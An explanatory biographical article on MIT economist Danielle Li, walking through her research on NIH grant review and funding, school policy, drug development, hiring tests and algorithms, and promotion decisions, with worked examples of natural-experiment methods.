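# Danielle Li: career and research of an MIT economist of innovation, hiring and AI at work

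## Who is Danielle Li, and how did she become an economist?

Danielle Li is an economist and the David Sarnoff Professor of Management of Technology at the Sloan School of Management, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She studies how organisations judge ideas, projects and people. Her research has examined how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, chooses among grant applications, and how companies decide which drugs to develop and whom to hire and promote. Since 2023 she has also published on generative AI at work and on who owns the expertise contained in workers' records.

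Li is also a Faculty Research Fellow of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), according to her faculty page, MIT Sloan's *Danielle Li*. The NBER is a private research organisation with a network of more than 1,800 scholars, most of them at North American universities, as NBER's *Affiliated Scholars* explains. Affiliates keep their university jobs. They can also publish in the bureau's working paper series and attend its meetings several times a year, as one new affiliate said in ASU News' *National Bureau of Economic Research names ASU public affairs professor* (2024). Economists circulate working papers before journal publication so that others can use and criticise them. Much of Li's research first appeared as working papers, and some of it never appeared in a journal.

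Li is an NBER fellow, a title normally held by scholars without tenure, although she has had tenure since 2022. Tenure only makes a scholar eligible for the senior rank of research associate, and her name is not among the 49 fellows whose promotion NBER (2025) announced that autumn.

### From Harvard to MIT

Li grew up in New Hampshire and graduated from Harvard College in 2005 with a degree in mathematics and the history of science. *The economics of missed opportunities*, a 2022 MIT News profile, traces her path into economics to a development economics course she took at MIT while studying at Harvard. Li told MIT News that the course "made a huge difference". Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who later shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in economics, taught it together. With Sendhil Mullainathan, they had recently founded the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research centre that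 tests anti-poverty programmes with field experiments, typically by choosing at random which villages get a programme and comparing them with villages that don't.

After Harvard, she spent 2005–06 as a J-PAL project coordinator in Udaipur, in north-western India, and then entered MIT's doctoral programme in economics. According to her curriculum vitae, MIT Sloan's *Danielle Li* (2021), while she was a doctoral student at MIT she worked as a resident tutor in a Harvard undergraduate house and advised Harvard students in applied mathematics and economics. This may explain the occasional confusion about where she trained as an economist.

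Li's advisers were David Autor, a labour economist, and Pierre Azoulay, who studies the economics of science. Her 2012 thesis, *Essays on the organization of science and education*, reflects both interests, with two chapters on grant review at the NIH and two on schools. The first NIH chapter grew into an article that won the 2019 best paper prize of the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*.

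Li was an assistant professor at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management from 2012 to 2014 and at Harvard Business School from 2014 to 2017. In 2017 she moved to MIT Sloan and joined the NBER. MIT gave her tenure in 2022, and in April 2023 she became a research fellow of IZA, an international network of labour economists, according to IZA's *Danielle Li*. Her 2021 CV also lists best paper prizes from two finance conferences, associate editorships at *Management Science* and the *International Journal of Industrial Organization*, and a seat on the advisory council of the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which is part of the NIH, the agency whose decisions she studies.

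### Experiments that nobody designed

Researchers at J-PAL can often run randomized experiments. Most of the questions Li took up afterwards do not allow this. No government, for example, will assign head teachers to schools at random so that an economist can measure the result. Li instead looks for natural experiments, in which a rule, a delay or an accident, rather than the researcher, decides whom a change affects.

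Suppose a state promises free bus passes to pupils in two towns, Ashford and Barton, but the printer delivers Barton's passes a year late. In Ashford, the average pupil misses 20 days of school before the passes arrive and 14 days after. In Barton, still without passes, absences go from 18 days to 16. Absences fall by 6 days in Ashford, but they also fall by 2 days in Barton, perhaps because of a milder winter, so 6 − 2 = 4 days is a better estimate of the passes' effect than the full 6. This calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a group not yet affected.

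The weak point is the assumption that Ashford's absences would also have fallen by 2 days without the passes, which nobody can observe. Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but not proven.

### Two early papers on schools

In *School Accountability and Principal Mobility*, Li (2012) used this reasoning to study the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law enacted in January 2002. The act required every public school to bring its pupils, and each sizeable ethnic or income group among them, up to the same pass mark in reading and mathematics. Schools that received federal money for poor children, known as Title I schools, faced penalties that grew with each year of failure. After four years of failure, the district could replace the principal.

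Li used records from North Carolina, where the change was abrupt. The state's existing rating scheme rewarded improvement, and only 7 schools fell short of its standards in 2001–02. A year later, 53 percent of schools missed the new federal target. Principals' pay still followed a statewide scale based mainly on experience, education and school size, so a principal in a poor neighbourhood now ran a much higher risk of sanctions for the same salary. Li asked whether good principals would leave.

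Li needed a way to measure how good each principal was. Test scores alone would not work, because a principal in a rich suburb gets high scores whatever he or she does. Li therefore looked at principals who had switched schools before the law and estimated how much pupils' scores differed under each of them, after allowing for lasting differences between the schools. She then predicted each school's risk of failing from the make-up of its pupils before 2002, which the principal could not be blamed for. Finally, she used difference-in-differences to test whether the average quality of principals changed more at high-risk schools than at low-risk ones after the law came in.

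Average principal quality in mathematics fell by about a third of a standard deviation (a common measure of spread) at schools where the risk of failing was one standard deviation higher. The drop was concentrated in Title I schools, where the penalties applied, and the trend changed around the time the law was introduced. Principals at schools at risk of failing did not move more often than before, but when the more effective ones moved, they now went to schools with a lower risk of failing and more pupils already at grade level.

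The obvious worry is the sample, which shrank from 4,890 principals to 214 because Li could rate only those who had switched schools. The schools in her final sample were more urban and more often elementary than the state's schools as a whole. She also could not test whether the law pushed weak principals into retirement, which would count in its favour. And because she rated principals on their record before 2002, her estimate leaves out any extra effort the law prompted from them. Other studies of that effort found effects on test scores that ranged from none to positive. The paper is good evidence that the law moved effective principals away from poor children, but it does not settle whether those children were worse off overall.

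Later work supports one of its premises, that official ratings affect a principal's career. Cullen, Hanushek and colleagues (2016) compared principals of Texas elementary schools on either side of the cutoff between "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ratings. They found that an acceptable rating raised principals' pay and their chance of staying in the job.

The other education paper was about school vouchers, which give parents public money to spend on private schooling. The number of families who would switch to private schools because of a voucher depends on how much they care about price. That is hard to measure because tuition is not set at random. Where parents are keen on private schools, fees and enrolment may both be high, so a simple comparison would wrongly suggest that high fees attract pupils. In *Cheaper by the Dozen*, Dynarski, Gruber and Li (2010) got around this problem by using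 the discounts that many Catholic schools give to siblings. The team knew to look for these discounts because Susan Dynarski had attended such a school. They collected the fees of 1,760 schools from 60 Catholic dioceses and matched them to confidential Census records. Two schools in Columbus, Ohio, show how the comparison works.

| School | Yearly cost, one child | Yearly cost, two children | Added cost of the second child |
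|---|---|---|---|
| St. Catherine's | $1,125 | $1,450 | $325 |
| Blessed Sacrament | $1,200 | $2,400 | $1,200 |

This comparison uses family size where the bus-pass example used time. Larger families may feel differently about private school, and the two neighbourhoods may differ, but neither difference explains why a second child costs $875 more at one school than at the other. Price is the likely reason if two-child families, compared with one-child families in the same neighbourhood, are less likely to choose private school near Blessed Sacrament than near St. Catherine's. The spacing of children also matters, since a discount applies only while siblings are enrolled together.

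When Dynarski and colleagues accounted for family composition but not neighbourhood, an extra $1,000 in tuition was associated with a rise of 0.45 percentage points in the chance that a family used private school. The relationship reversed when they compared only families within the same small Census area, typically about 1,500 people, with an extra $1,000 associated with a fall of 0.36 percentage points.

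Their main estimate, which counts the cost of all of a family's years at elementary school, is that a 10 percent rise in tuition would cut Catholic school attendance by about 1.9 percent (an elasticity of −0.19). Poorer families reacted far more strongly, with an elasticity of −0.44 in the bottom third of incomes and −0.09 in the top third. This is evidence against earlier researchers' assumption that children who used vouchers would resemble those already in private schools. The size of the overall effect is less certain. The elasticity was −0.14 in a stricter test that compared only neighbours with the same number of school-age children, and it shrank by a further third when they adjusted for parents' characteristics.

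Dynarski and colleagues first issued the study in October 2009 as NBER Working Paper 15461. By April 2021 neither education paper had appeared in a journal, and Li listed both on her CV under "older working papers". They carry less weight than her published articles, but they show the method clearly.

### Data debris and organisational imagination

"Some people learn about the world by talking to people," Li told MIT News. She prefers to study "the data debris people leave as they move through the world". The Catholic schools paper suggests why. Li and her coauthors interviewed principals, who said that they set the basic fee to break even and saw the family rate as a way to stay affordable for large families. This suggested that the discounts were not a response to local demand. Li and her coauthors then checked the claim against the records and found that discounts were no larger where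 families were larger. But principals could not have said how many families a discount had won over, and parents may not know what they would have done at a price they never faced. Researchers can estimate the effect from the enrolment records of families who faced different prices.

Li describes her research in terms of the same gap between what happened and what would have happened. She acknowledged to MIT News that her studies of drug development and of employees look unrelated, but said that people deciding which project to fund or which person to hire are "trying to imagine a world that's not this one", which she calls "organizational imagination". A grant committee has to imagine what each proposal would produce, and afterwards it sees results only from the ones it funded. The missing results also make it hard for an economist to judge whether the committee chose well. A natural experiment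 helps when some accident gives money or a job to a candidate the organisation would otherwise have rejected.

Li gave this retrospective account in 2022, and it fits her later work better than her earliest. In her thesis she described her theme as how organisations "inform and distort the implementation of public policy", and a parent's choice of school is not an example of an organisation using its imagination. Still, the idea includes a claim that evidence could disprove. Li said it "feels unimaginative to me" to assume, as economists often do, that organisations already decide about as well as they can. In her view, a firm that keeps hiring the same kind of person never learns whether someone else would have been better.

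## What has she found about how science and new drugs are funded?

Governments can encourage research by rewarding results, as patents do, or by paying for the work in advance through grants. Patents do little for basic science or for patients who cannot pay. In *How Effective is Peer Review?*, presented at an NIH meeting, Li (2015) summed up the worry about grants: "Can the government pick winners?" She has studied whether NIH reviewers choose well and what the agency's money produces.

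Most of her evidence concerns the R01, the NIH's main grant for research projects, which accounts for about half of its grant spending. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013) describes how the agency chose among proposals in the years she studied. Each proposal went to a study section, a committee of active scientists in one field. Up to three members read and scored it first, and the committee rejected the weakest third to half of proposals without discussion. After discussing each remaining proposal, every member voted on a score. The NIH converted the average into a percentile showing what share of the committee's proposals that year had scored better, so a lower percentile was better. Each NIH institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, then funded the proposals assigned to it in order of percentile until its budget ran out. More than 80 percent of applicants received no funding.

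### Do reviewers choose well?

In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Li and Leila Agha, an economist then at Boston University, examined 137,215 R01 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, they counted the articles that acknowledged it within five years, the citations to those articles up to 2013, and the patents that cited either the grant or its articles. They left out rejected proposals because money itself helps scientists publish, so comparing winners with losers would have mixed up the effect of the money with the reviewers' skill.

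A correlation between scores and results would not show that reviewers had contributed anything. If scientists at famous universities write the most cited papers and committees simply favour famous universities, scores would predict citations even if nobody had read the proposals. Li and Agha therefore controlled for more and more of the applicant's background and checked how much of the correlation remained. The table shows the drop in output associated with a score one standard deviation (about 10 points) worse.

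| Held constant | Fewer publications | Fewer citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6% | 18.6% |
| Committee, year and institute | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| Also the applicant's publication record | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Also career stage, past grants, university, gender and ethnicity | 7.3% | 14.8% |

Applicants' publication records explain some of the link between review scores and citations, but prestige and experience in winning grants explain almost none of the rest. Reviewers seem to have learned something from the proposals that was not on the applicants' CVs. With the same factors held constant, the worse score was also associated with 14 percent fewer patents and 22 percent fewer articles among the most cited 0.1 percent of their year.

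Scores were most informative at the very top. Grants with a percentile near 0 produced about twice as many of these rare articles as grants near 10, but the score made practically no difference between 20 and 30. Reviewers did not help screen out work that few people would cite.

A year later, three microbiologists, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), used the same data to argue nearly the opposite in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, scores accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in productivity. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant in the more cited half would have had a 58 percent chance of being funded, compared with 50 percent if the choice had been random. Of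 the grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17 percent received no citations.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because scores can improve the average of thousands of decisions and still be nearly useless for predicting how one grant will turn out. The average grant in Li and Agha's sample earned 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15 percent difference is about 43 citations, which is small compared with that spread.

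The microbiologists noted that citations per paper had roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while the NIH was becoming more selective, which could create a false link between good scores and citations. Li and Agha had already dealt with this by comparing grants from the same year. A stronger objection was that 13 percent of R01s in 2003–2007 were funded despite missing the cutoff, and that the NIH often trimmed the budgets of such grants. Smaller budgets could lower output regardless of what the reviewers had thought.

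The choice of statistical model matters too. A handful of grants attract enormous numbers of citations, and they can swamp an analysis of raw counts. The economist Matt Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, prefers Li and Agha's approach, which looks at percentage differences, though he thinks both teams show that scores are not very informative. (Clancy later wrote a paper with Li.)

Neither team could see what the rejected proposals would have produced. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, warned that this makes funded grants a poor test of scores, because their range of scores is narrow and the few weaker proposals that get money are not a random selection. A 2009 federal stimulus law created a natural experiment by giving the NIH $1.7 billion for projects it would normally have turned down. Clancy reports that Park, Lee and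 Kim (2015) followed these projects and found that a normally funded project had a 7 percent chance of producing an article in the most cited 5 percent of the group, compared with 4 percent for a stimulus project. So the committees' ranking carried some information about the proposals they rejected, though again not much.

Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could pick the best 20 percent of proposals and let a lottery decide among them. Both teams' evidence suggests that a lottery would lose little among proposals scoring between about 3 and 20. It would lose more at the very top, where even Fang's team found that grants scoring 2 or better earned significantly more citations. A lottery that exempted the few best proposals would fit the data better. Whether it would be worth adopting also depends on how much of scientists' time it would save, which Li and Agha did not measure.

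### Knowledge and favouritism

Reviewers with relevant knowledge probably gained it by working on similar problems, but that work may also make them want more money for their field. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017) examines this conflict. The article won Li the 2019 prize, and her CV lists it as "Information vs. Bias in Evaluation".

Her method distinguishes favouritism, which moves the funding rates of strong and weak proposals in the same direction, from knowledge, which widens the gap between them. Suppose a committee with no specialist in an applicant's area funds 25 percent of strong proposals and 15 percent of weak ones. Adding a specialist who is partial to the area but no better informed might raise the rates to 30 and 20 percent. Adding one who is better informed but impartial might change them to 30 and 10 percent. With enough decisions, an economist can estimate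 the size of each effect.

To do this, Li had to measure the quality of all the proposals, including the rejected ones. R01 applicants often propose work that is nearly finished and publish it whether or not they win the grant. For each proposal, she therefore searched for articles by the same scientist that came out too soon after the review for the grant to have paid for them. She kept those whose titles or abstracts shared at least four meaningful words with the proposal's title, and used citations to these articles to measure the proposal's quality.

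Li deliberately made the matching strict. For one Stanford proposal on the parasite *Toxoplasma*, it found one of the three articles that later acknowledged the grant. She also checked that proposals just above the funding cutoff did not score higher on her measure than those just below it. Higher scores above the cutoff would have meant that the grant money was affecting her measure of quality.

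To measure how close reviewers were to applicants, Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But good scientists get cited more, so applicants with many related reviewers may be better scientists. The committees have permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who are called in as needed. The two groups have broadly similar scientific records, but permanent members have more influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. If two reviewers had cited each applicant, but one applicant's were both permanent and the other's both temporary, the first applicant was related to more influential reviewers but was not necessarily a better scientist.

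In her 2013 draft, which covers almost 100,000 applications, Li found that specialists favored proposals in their own area but were also much better at judging their quality. Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, as much as if the proposal had been better by a quarter of a standard deviation. The link between quality and funding was over 50 percent stronger for applicants with at least one related permanent member.

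Li then estimated what would happen if committees treated these applicants as if no influential member worked in their area, which would remove both the favouritism and the knowledge. In the published version, the average quality of funded projects fell by around 3 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). The favouritism was modest, so the weaker proposals it got funded lowered quality less than the specialists' knowledge raised it. The difference is small, and the published abstract says only that expertise "weakly" dominates.

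This is a good argument against banning close colleagues from reviewing each other, at least if the aim is to maximise citations. But a scientist who expects bias may not bother to apply, as Li pointed out in Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013): "Am I going to put effort into making a good application?" Her data exclude people who never applied, so the 3 percent leaves out whatever science loses when a field seems closed to outsiders.

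### What does the money produce?

Li studied whether NIH grants produce results in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), written with Pierre Azoulay, her former adviser, and the economists Joshua Graff Zivin and Bhaven Sampat. The paper avoids simply comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones, since the NIH may give more to fields where discoveries are already close.

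The chance variation comes from the NIH's rules. Committees score proposals by scientific field, but institutes fund them by disease, and each institute has its own cutoff. If the cancer institute receives stronger applications than the diabetes institute one year, a cancer proposal can be turned down with a score that would have won funding for a diabetes proposal. Some research areas therefore have several proposals just above a cutoff and others have several just below, although the work is about equally promising. The team used these chance differences to compare later patenting by drug and biotechnology companies across areas.

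They found that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.7 private-sector patents, or about one for every $3.7 million. The net figure accounts for the possibility that public money only replaces research companies would have paid for anyway. A patent may not lead to a medicine, and the estimate applies to small changes in a large budget.

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the NIH budget by nearly 40 percent. Azoulay told Fierce Biotech, in *'Alternative history' of the NIH*, that the earlier study was about "small changes at the margin" and could not show what a cut that large would do. He, Sampat, Li and Clancy published *What if NIH funding had been 40% smaller?* in *Science* that September.

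The team used the scores given to grants funded from 1980 to 2007, assumed that every institute had lost 40 percent of its budget, and marked the grants with the worst scores as "at risk". They then searched the patents of the 557 small-molecule drugs with a new active ingredient that US regulators approved between 2000 and 2023 for links to those grants. The counts below come from MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* and Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025).

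| Evidence in a drug's patents | Any NIH grant | At-risk grant |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges NIH funding directly | 40 drugs (7.1%) | 14 drugs (2.5%) |
| Cites at least one NIH-funded article | 331 drugs (59.4%) | 286 drugs (51.4%) |
| At least a quarter of citations are to at-risk research | n/a | 65 drugs (11.7%) |

The leukaemia drug Gleevec is among the 286. The figure that made the headlines, "more than half", relies on a loose definition of a link between a drug and a grant. A patent may cite an article only as background, and another laboratory might have made the same discovery with other money. The figure also rises with the number of articles each patent cites. If at-risk grants produced 40 percent of NIH-funded articles and a patent cited five NIH-funded articles at random, the chance that at least one came from an at-risk grant would be 92 percent. With a loose enough definition,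 nearly every drug has a link to the NIH. *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs* counts basic research on a drug's biological target and finds that the NIH contributed to 386 of the 387 products approved from 2010 to 2019.

Li and her co-authors acknowledged that a patent can cite a study for many reasons and that one citation doesn't prove the drug depended on it, so they added the 25 percent threshold. The 65 drugs that meet it are a better guide to heavy reliance on at-risk research, although even these might have appeared later or by another route without that research.

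Other limits bias the study in the opposite direction. It leaves out vaccines, gene therapies and other biological drugs, and it misses discoveries that contributed to a drug only indirectly, through later research. It also cannot count the scientists who would never have had a career with less NIH funding. Azoulay told Fierce Biotech that "people should take the analysis seriously, even if they don't take it literally", which seems about right. Azoulay and Sampat have both received NIH funding, according to MIT News.

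The result also bears on the dispute about peer review. At-risk grants account for 14 of the 40 drugs with direct links, or 35 percent, which is not far below their share of the budget. If review scores sharply separated good science from bad, these grants should have led to little of value. Drugs connected to at-risk research were also no less valuable than others, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* (2025). Fourteen drugs are too few to prove much, but they fit the view that committees rank the proposals they fund only slightly better than a lottery would.

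### Companies and regulators

"Missing Novelty in Drug Development", by Li, Joshua Krieger and Dimitris Papanikolaou, found that large drug companies wait until their finances are especially strong before they pursue novel drugs, according to a 2022 MIT News profile of Li. Economists would expect a large company with many projects to take on a risky one whenever the likely payoff justified it, regardless of how much cash the company had. Li, Agha and Soomi Kim found that companies also respond to demand. After a change in insurance policies in 2012, they spent less on developing the kinds of drugs that insurers might no longer cover.

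Li, Lauren Cohen and Umit Gurun found that regulators approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before holidays. The three attribute this to officials trying to meet internal targets. Drugs approved at those times have more adverse effects, which suggests that officials review them less carefully.

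## What has she found about how firms hire and promote people?

In slides for a talk, Li (2022) wrote that employers, like grant committees, face this question about every candidate: "How well would they do, IF given the opportunity?" She has used company records to test how well employers answer it, in two studies of hiring and two of promotion.

### When managers overrule a test

A manager who interviews an applicant may notice something a written test misses, or may simply like people with the same hobbies. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Mitchell Hoffman of the University of Toronto, Lisa Kahn, then at Yale, and Li looked for signs of each at 15 companies that hire for the same low-skilled service job. They could not name the job but compared it to data entry and call centre work. The median worker stayed 99 days, and the first several weeks went on paid training, so employers badly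 wanted people who would stay.

The companies adopted an online test covering technical skills, personality, reasoning and situations at work. A formula turned the answers into a colour rating, with 48 percent of applicants rated green (the best), 32 percent yellow and 20 percent red. Managers saw the colour but could still hire whomever they preferred. Because the companies introduced the test at different locations at different times, the economists could use difference-in-differences on nearly 266,000 hires. People hired with the test stayed just over 25 percent longer. ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You* reports a 15 percent gain, which seems to come from an earlier draft. Hoffman and colleagues published the final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018.

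They then counted exceptions, cases where a manager hired someone while passing over a better-rated applicant. Some managers have more chances to make exceptions than others, so the economists divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible. Suppose 6 green and 4 yellow applicants compete for 2 jobs. If a manager hires two yellows, each is hired ahead of 6 greens, which makes 12 exceptions, the maximum. If the manager hires one yellow and one green, the yellow is hired ahead of the 5 remaining greens, for a rate of 5/12, or 42 percent. The average rate in the data was 22 percent.

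Managers who overruled the test more often had worse results, which suggests they weren't doing so only when they knew something useful. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, overruling the test at a rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires staying about 6 percent less time. Introducing the test also helped much less at locations where managers often overruled it.

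The data do not record job offers, which weakens the evidence because a manager who hires a yellow applicant after every green one has declined looks the same as a manager who ignored the greens. The result held when the economists kept only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where it is less likely, but still possible, that every green declined before a yellow was hired. They also looked at better-rated applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Among these, greens stayed 14 percent longer and yellows 12 percent longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens stayed only 4 percent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and that estimate is imprecise.

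Managers may also have wanted something other than long tenure, such as speed. A fast worker who leaves after three months could be worth more than a slow one who stays for six. The economists had data on output per hour, such as the number of calls completed, for 62,427 workers at six of the companies. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a very small gain, so speed is a poor explanation for the exceptions. But output per hour does not measure accuracy or politeness to callers, and a manager who cared about either would look mistaken in this study.

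Hoffman and colleagues suggest that companies could limit the discretion of managers who make many exceptions. They warn that this could demoralise managers and that the result may not apply to skilled work, where a manager's private knowledge may be more useful. They cite Li and Agha's study of NIH reviewers as one example.

### Interviewing people to learn about them

Employers build hiring software from the records of people they have already considered, and those records contain little information about the kinds of people they have rarely interviewed. If the software then recommends only safe choices, the employer never collects the missing information. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested an algorithm designed to avoid this problem. Peter Bergman is an economist at the University of Texas at Austin. Lindsey Raymond was at MIT and later studied generative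 AI in customer support with Li. The three circulated a first version in 2020, and the *Review of Economic Studies* published the article in 2026.

The algorithm allows for exploration, which means choosing an option partly to learn how good it is. It does this by adding a bonus for uncertainty to an applicant's predicted success. In a simple invented version, score = success rate + 0.5/√n, where n is the number of people from the applicant's group whom the company has already tried.

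| | Success rate | People tried | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 400 | 0.025 | 0.325 |
| Group B at first | 25% | 25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Group B later | 25% | 100 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Group B has done slightly worse so far, but 25 people is a small sample, and the bonus puts the group ahead. The company therefore interviews people from group B. If they still succeed 25 percent of the time after 100 trials, the bonus has shrunk and the company goes back to preferring group A. If their success rate rises to 30 percent instead, group B scores 0.35 and stays ahead. With an algorithm that only predicts, the company would choose group A throughout and learn nothing more about group B.

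The real algorithm estimates each applicant's chance of getting the job from education, work history, demographics and other details, rather than sorting people into groups. It then adds a bonus, which is larger the more unusual that combination of details is among the people it has data on. An uncommon degree or membership in a small ethnic group can therefore increase the bonus.

Li and her coauthors studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants after reading their applications, yet only about one interview in ten led to a hire. They trained the exploring algorithm and an ordinary predictive one on applications from 2016 and 2017. They then had each choose whom to interview from the applicants of January 2018 to April 2019, with the same number of interviews as the recruiters had granted.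 Both kept updating as results came in.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Prediction only | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Prediction plus exploration | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

About 13 percent of the applicants in this period were Black or Hispanic. Compared with the recruiters' choices, the predictive algorithm cut their share of interviews by more than half, and the exploring algorithm more than doubled it. Both algorithms appeared to choose people who were much more likely to get the job than those the recruiters chose.

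The estimates in the last column need justification because the company never interviewed most of the people the algorithms chose. The economists addressed this in three ways. First, they looked only at applicants who were interviewed, and compared those the algorithms ranked highly with those favored by a statistical model of the recruiters' choices. Among applicants that only the exploring algorithm placed in its top half, about 17 percent got the job, compared with 6 percent of those that only the recruiter model placed in its top half.

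This comparison leaves out everyone the recruiters rejected, who may have been much worse. So the economists also used the results of similar people who got interviews to estimate how rejected applicants would have done, giving more weight to the kinds of people the algorithms favoured. The 32 and 27 percent in the table come from this method. It works only if recruiters had no useful information that is missing from the data. That is plausible here, since recruiters never met the applicants and generally did not see cover letters. However, they did see the name of an applicant's university, while the economists used only broad categories.

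The third method uses a natural experiment. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more generous with interviews than others. If recruiters could spot hidden talent, the strict ones should have picked stronger interviewees, but they did not. The economists then looked at applicants who got an interview only because they had drawn a generous recruiter. Among these applicants, 8.5 percent of those with high scores from the exploring algorithm got the job, compared with 6.3 percent of those with low scores. This gap is in the same direction as the other methods' results, but it is much smaller than the one in the table and could be due to the uncertainty around the two figures. That is a reason for caution about the claim that the algorithm would nearly triple the success rate of interviews.

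Success here meant being hired. The algorithms learned to find people whom this company would hire, so any prejudice among the managers who made the final decision would affect the results. Li and her coauthors had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired. Among those 180, the applicants recruiters would have favoured were less likely to earn a top rating, so there is at least no sign that recruiters were giving up easy hires to find better workers.

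It is not clear how much exploration improved hiring. The algorithm that didn't explore had the higher estimated success rate, and neither algorithm showed signs of learning over the 16 months. The exploring algorithm learned faster in simulations, but these were extreme. In one, the quality of Black applicants rose until all of them would have got the job. There is better evidence that the company could have interviewed far more Black and Hispanic applicants without lowering its success rate. Even when the economists hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm, 14 percent of the applicants it chose were Black or Hispanic. A predictive algorithm with a quota did much worse than either of the main ones, with an estimated success rate of about 10 percent. The quota forced it to pick minority applicants at a steady pace, whether or not strong ones had applied that month.

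### Promoting the best salesperson

The test study supports trusting numbers over a manager's judgement, but Li's work on promotion complicates this, because the numbers may measure how well someone does their current job rather than how well they would do the next one. In 1969 Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull proposed, half in jest, that employees rise until they reach a job they are bad at. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), Li, Alan Benson of the University of Minnesota and Kelly Shue of Yale tested a more precise version, that companies promote people who excel in their current job at the expense of those who would make the best managers.

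Their data came from a company that sells software for tracking sales and commissions, and covered 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011. Of these workers, 1,553 became managers. A worker who sold twice as much as an otherwise similar colleague was 32 percent more likely to be promoted in a given month. Being the top seller on a team raised the chance much further.

To measure how good the new managers were, the economists compared how much the same salespeople sold under different managers. Better sellers made worse managers. If one manager had sold twice as much as another before promotion, each of that manager's subordinates sold about 6 percent less. For a typical team of five, the total difference is nearly a third of one person's sales.

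This could still be consistent with good decisions, because the mediocre sellers who win promotion probably have some other quality that impressed their bosses and that other mediocre sellers lack. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at borderline promotions, using months when a firm was promoting unusually many people. Someone promoted only because it was such a month had barely met the firm's standard. If firms cared only about finding good managers, borderline candidates should turn out equally good whatever their sales. But those from the top third of sellers were much worse managers than those from the bottom third, which suggests that firms held star sellers to a lower standard.

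The pattern was just as strong among managers who took over a different team. This suggests that it wasn't simply due to luck, with a team having an exceptional year, its best seller winning promotion, and sales then returning to normal under the new manager. As far as the data could show, star sellers also didn't compensate by keeping good staff or by making more sales themselves.

The economists estimated that subordinates' sales would be about 30 percent higher if firms always promoted the team member with the best predicted managerial ability. By this measure, firms did slightly worse than if they had picked a team member at random. The 30 percent figure depends on a statistical model of how people who never became managers would have performed, so it is less certain than the basic pattern.

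Benson and colleagues suggest that promoting top salespeople may still have been sensible, because a promotion also rewards the person who gets it and gives everyone else a reason to work hard. If the top salesperson loses out to a colleague with average sales, others may decide that hard work won't be rewarded. On this reading, firms give up the 30 percent in management quality to keep their salespeople motivated, and the policy makes sense if that motivation is worth at least as much.

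Some of the evidence supports this. Firms put less weight on sales when managers ran larger teams, where a bad manager does more damage, and when commissions already gave workers a strong reason to sell. People who had outsold a newly promoted teammate were also about 23 percentage points less likely to still be at the firm a year later than otherwise similar teammates who had not. This is a correlation, but it suggests that firms risk losing top sellers when they pass them over. The study does not show whether the benefits add up to 30 percent, so it leaves open whether firms are making a mistake or a worthwhile trade-off.

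### Who has "potential"?

One remedy for the Peter Principle is to judge directly how well someone would do in the next job. Shue (2022), in *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, slides on her research with Benson and Li, called this "a common solution" but noted that people have to imagine potential. The sales data did not include workers' gender. For their next study, the three economists used the records of about 30,000 management-track employees at a large retail chain, which rated staff on both performance and potential.

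Benson, Li and Shue (2021) reported in a draft that women at the company received higher performance ratings than men but substantially lower potential ratings. The difference in potential ratings accounted for 30 to 50 percent of the gender gap in promotions. Benson, Li and Shue (2025) report in *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* that women made up about half of the lowest-paid tenth of managers and less than a third of the best-paid tenth, both at the company and in a national survey.

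The economists compared women and men who had similar scores for both performance and potential. In the next period, the women tended to earn higher performance scores, whether or not they had been promoted, according to WIA Report's *Study Finds Managers Rate Women's Performance High but Their Potential Low* (2021). Their lower potential ratings therefore do not seem to have been fair. Women also did better than men among those who only just won promotion. A company that demanded more of women would promote stronger women than men, and the difference would be clearest in these borderline cases.

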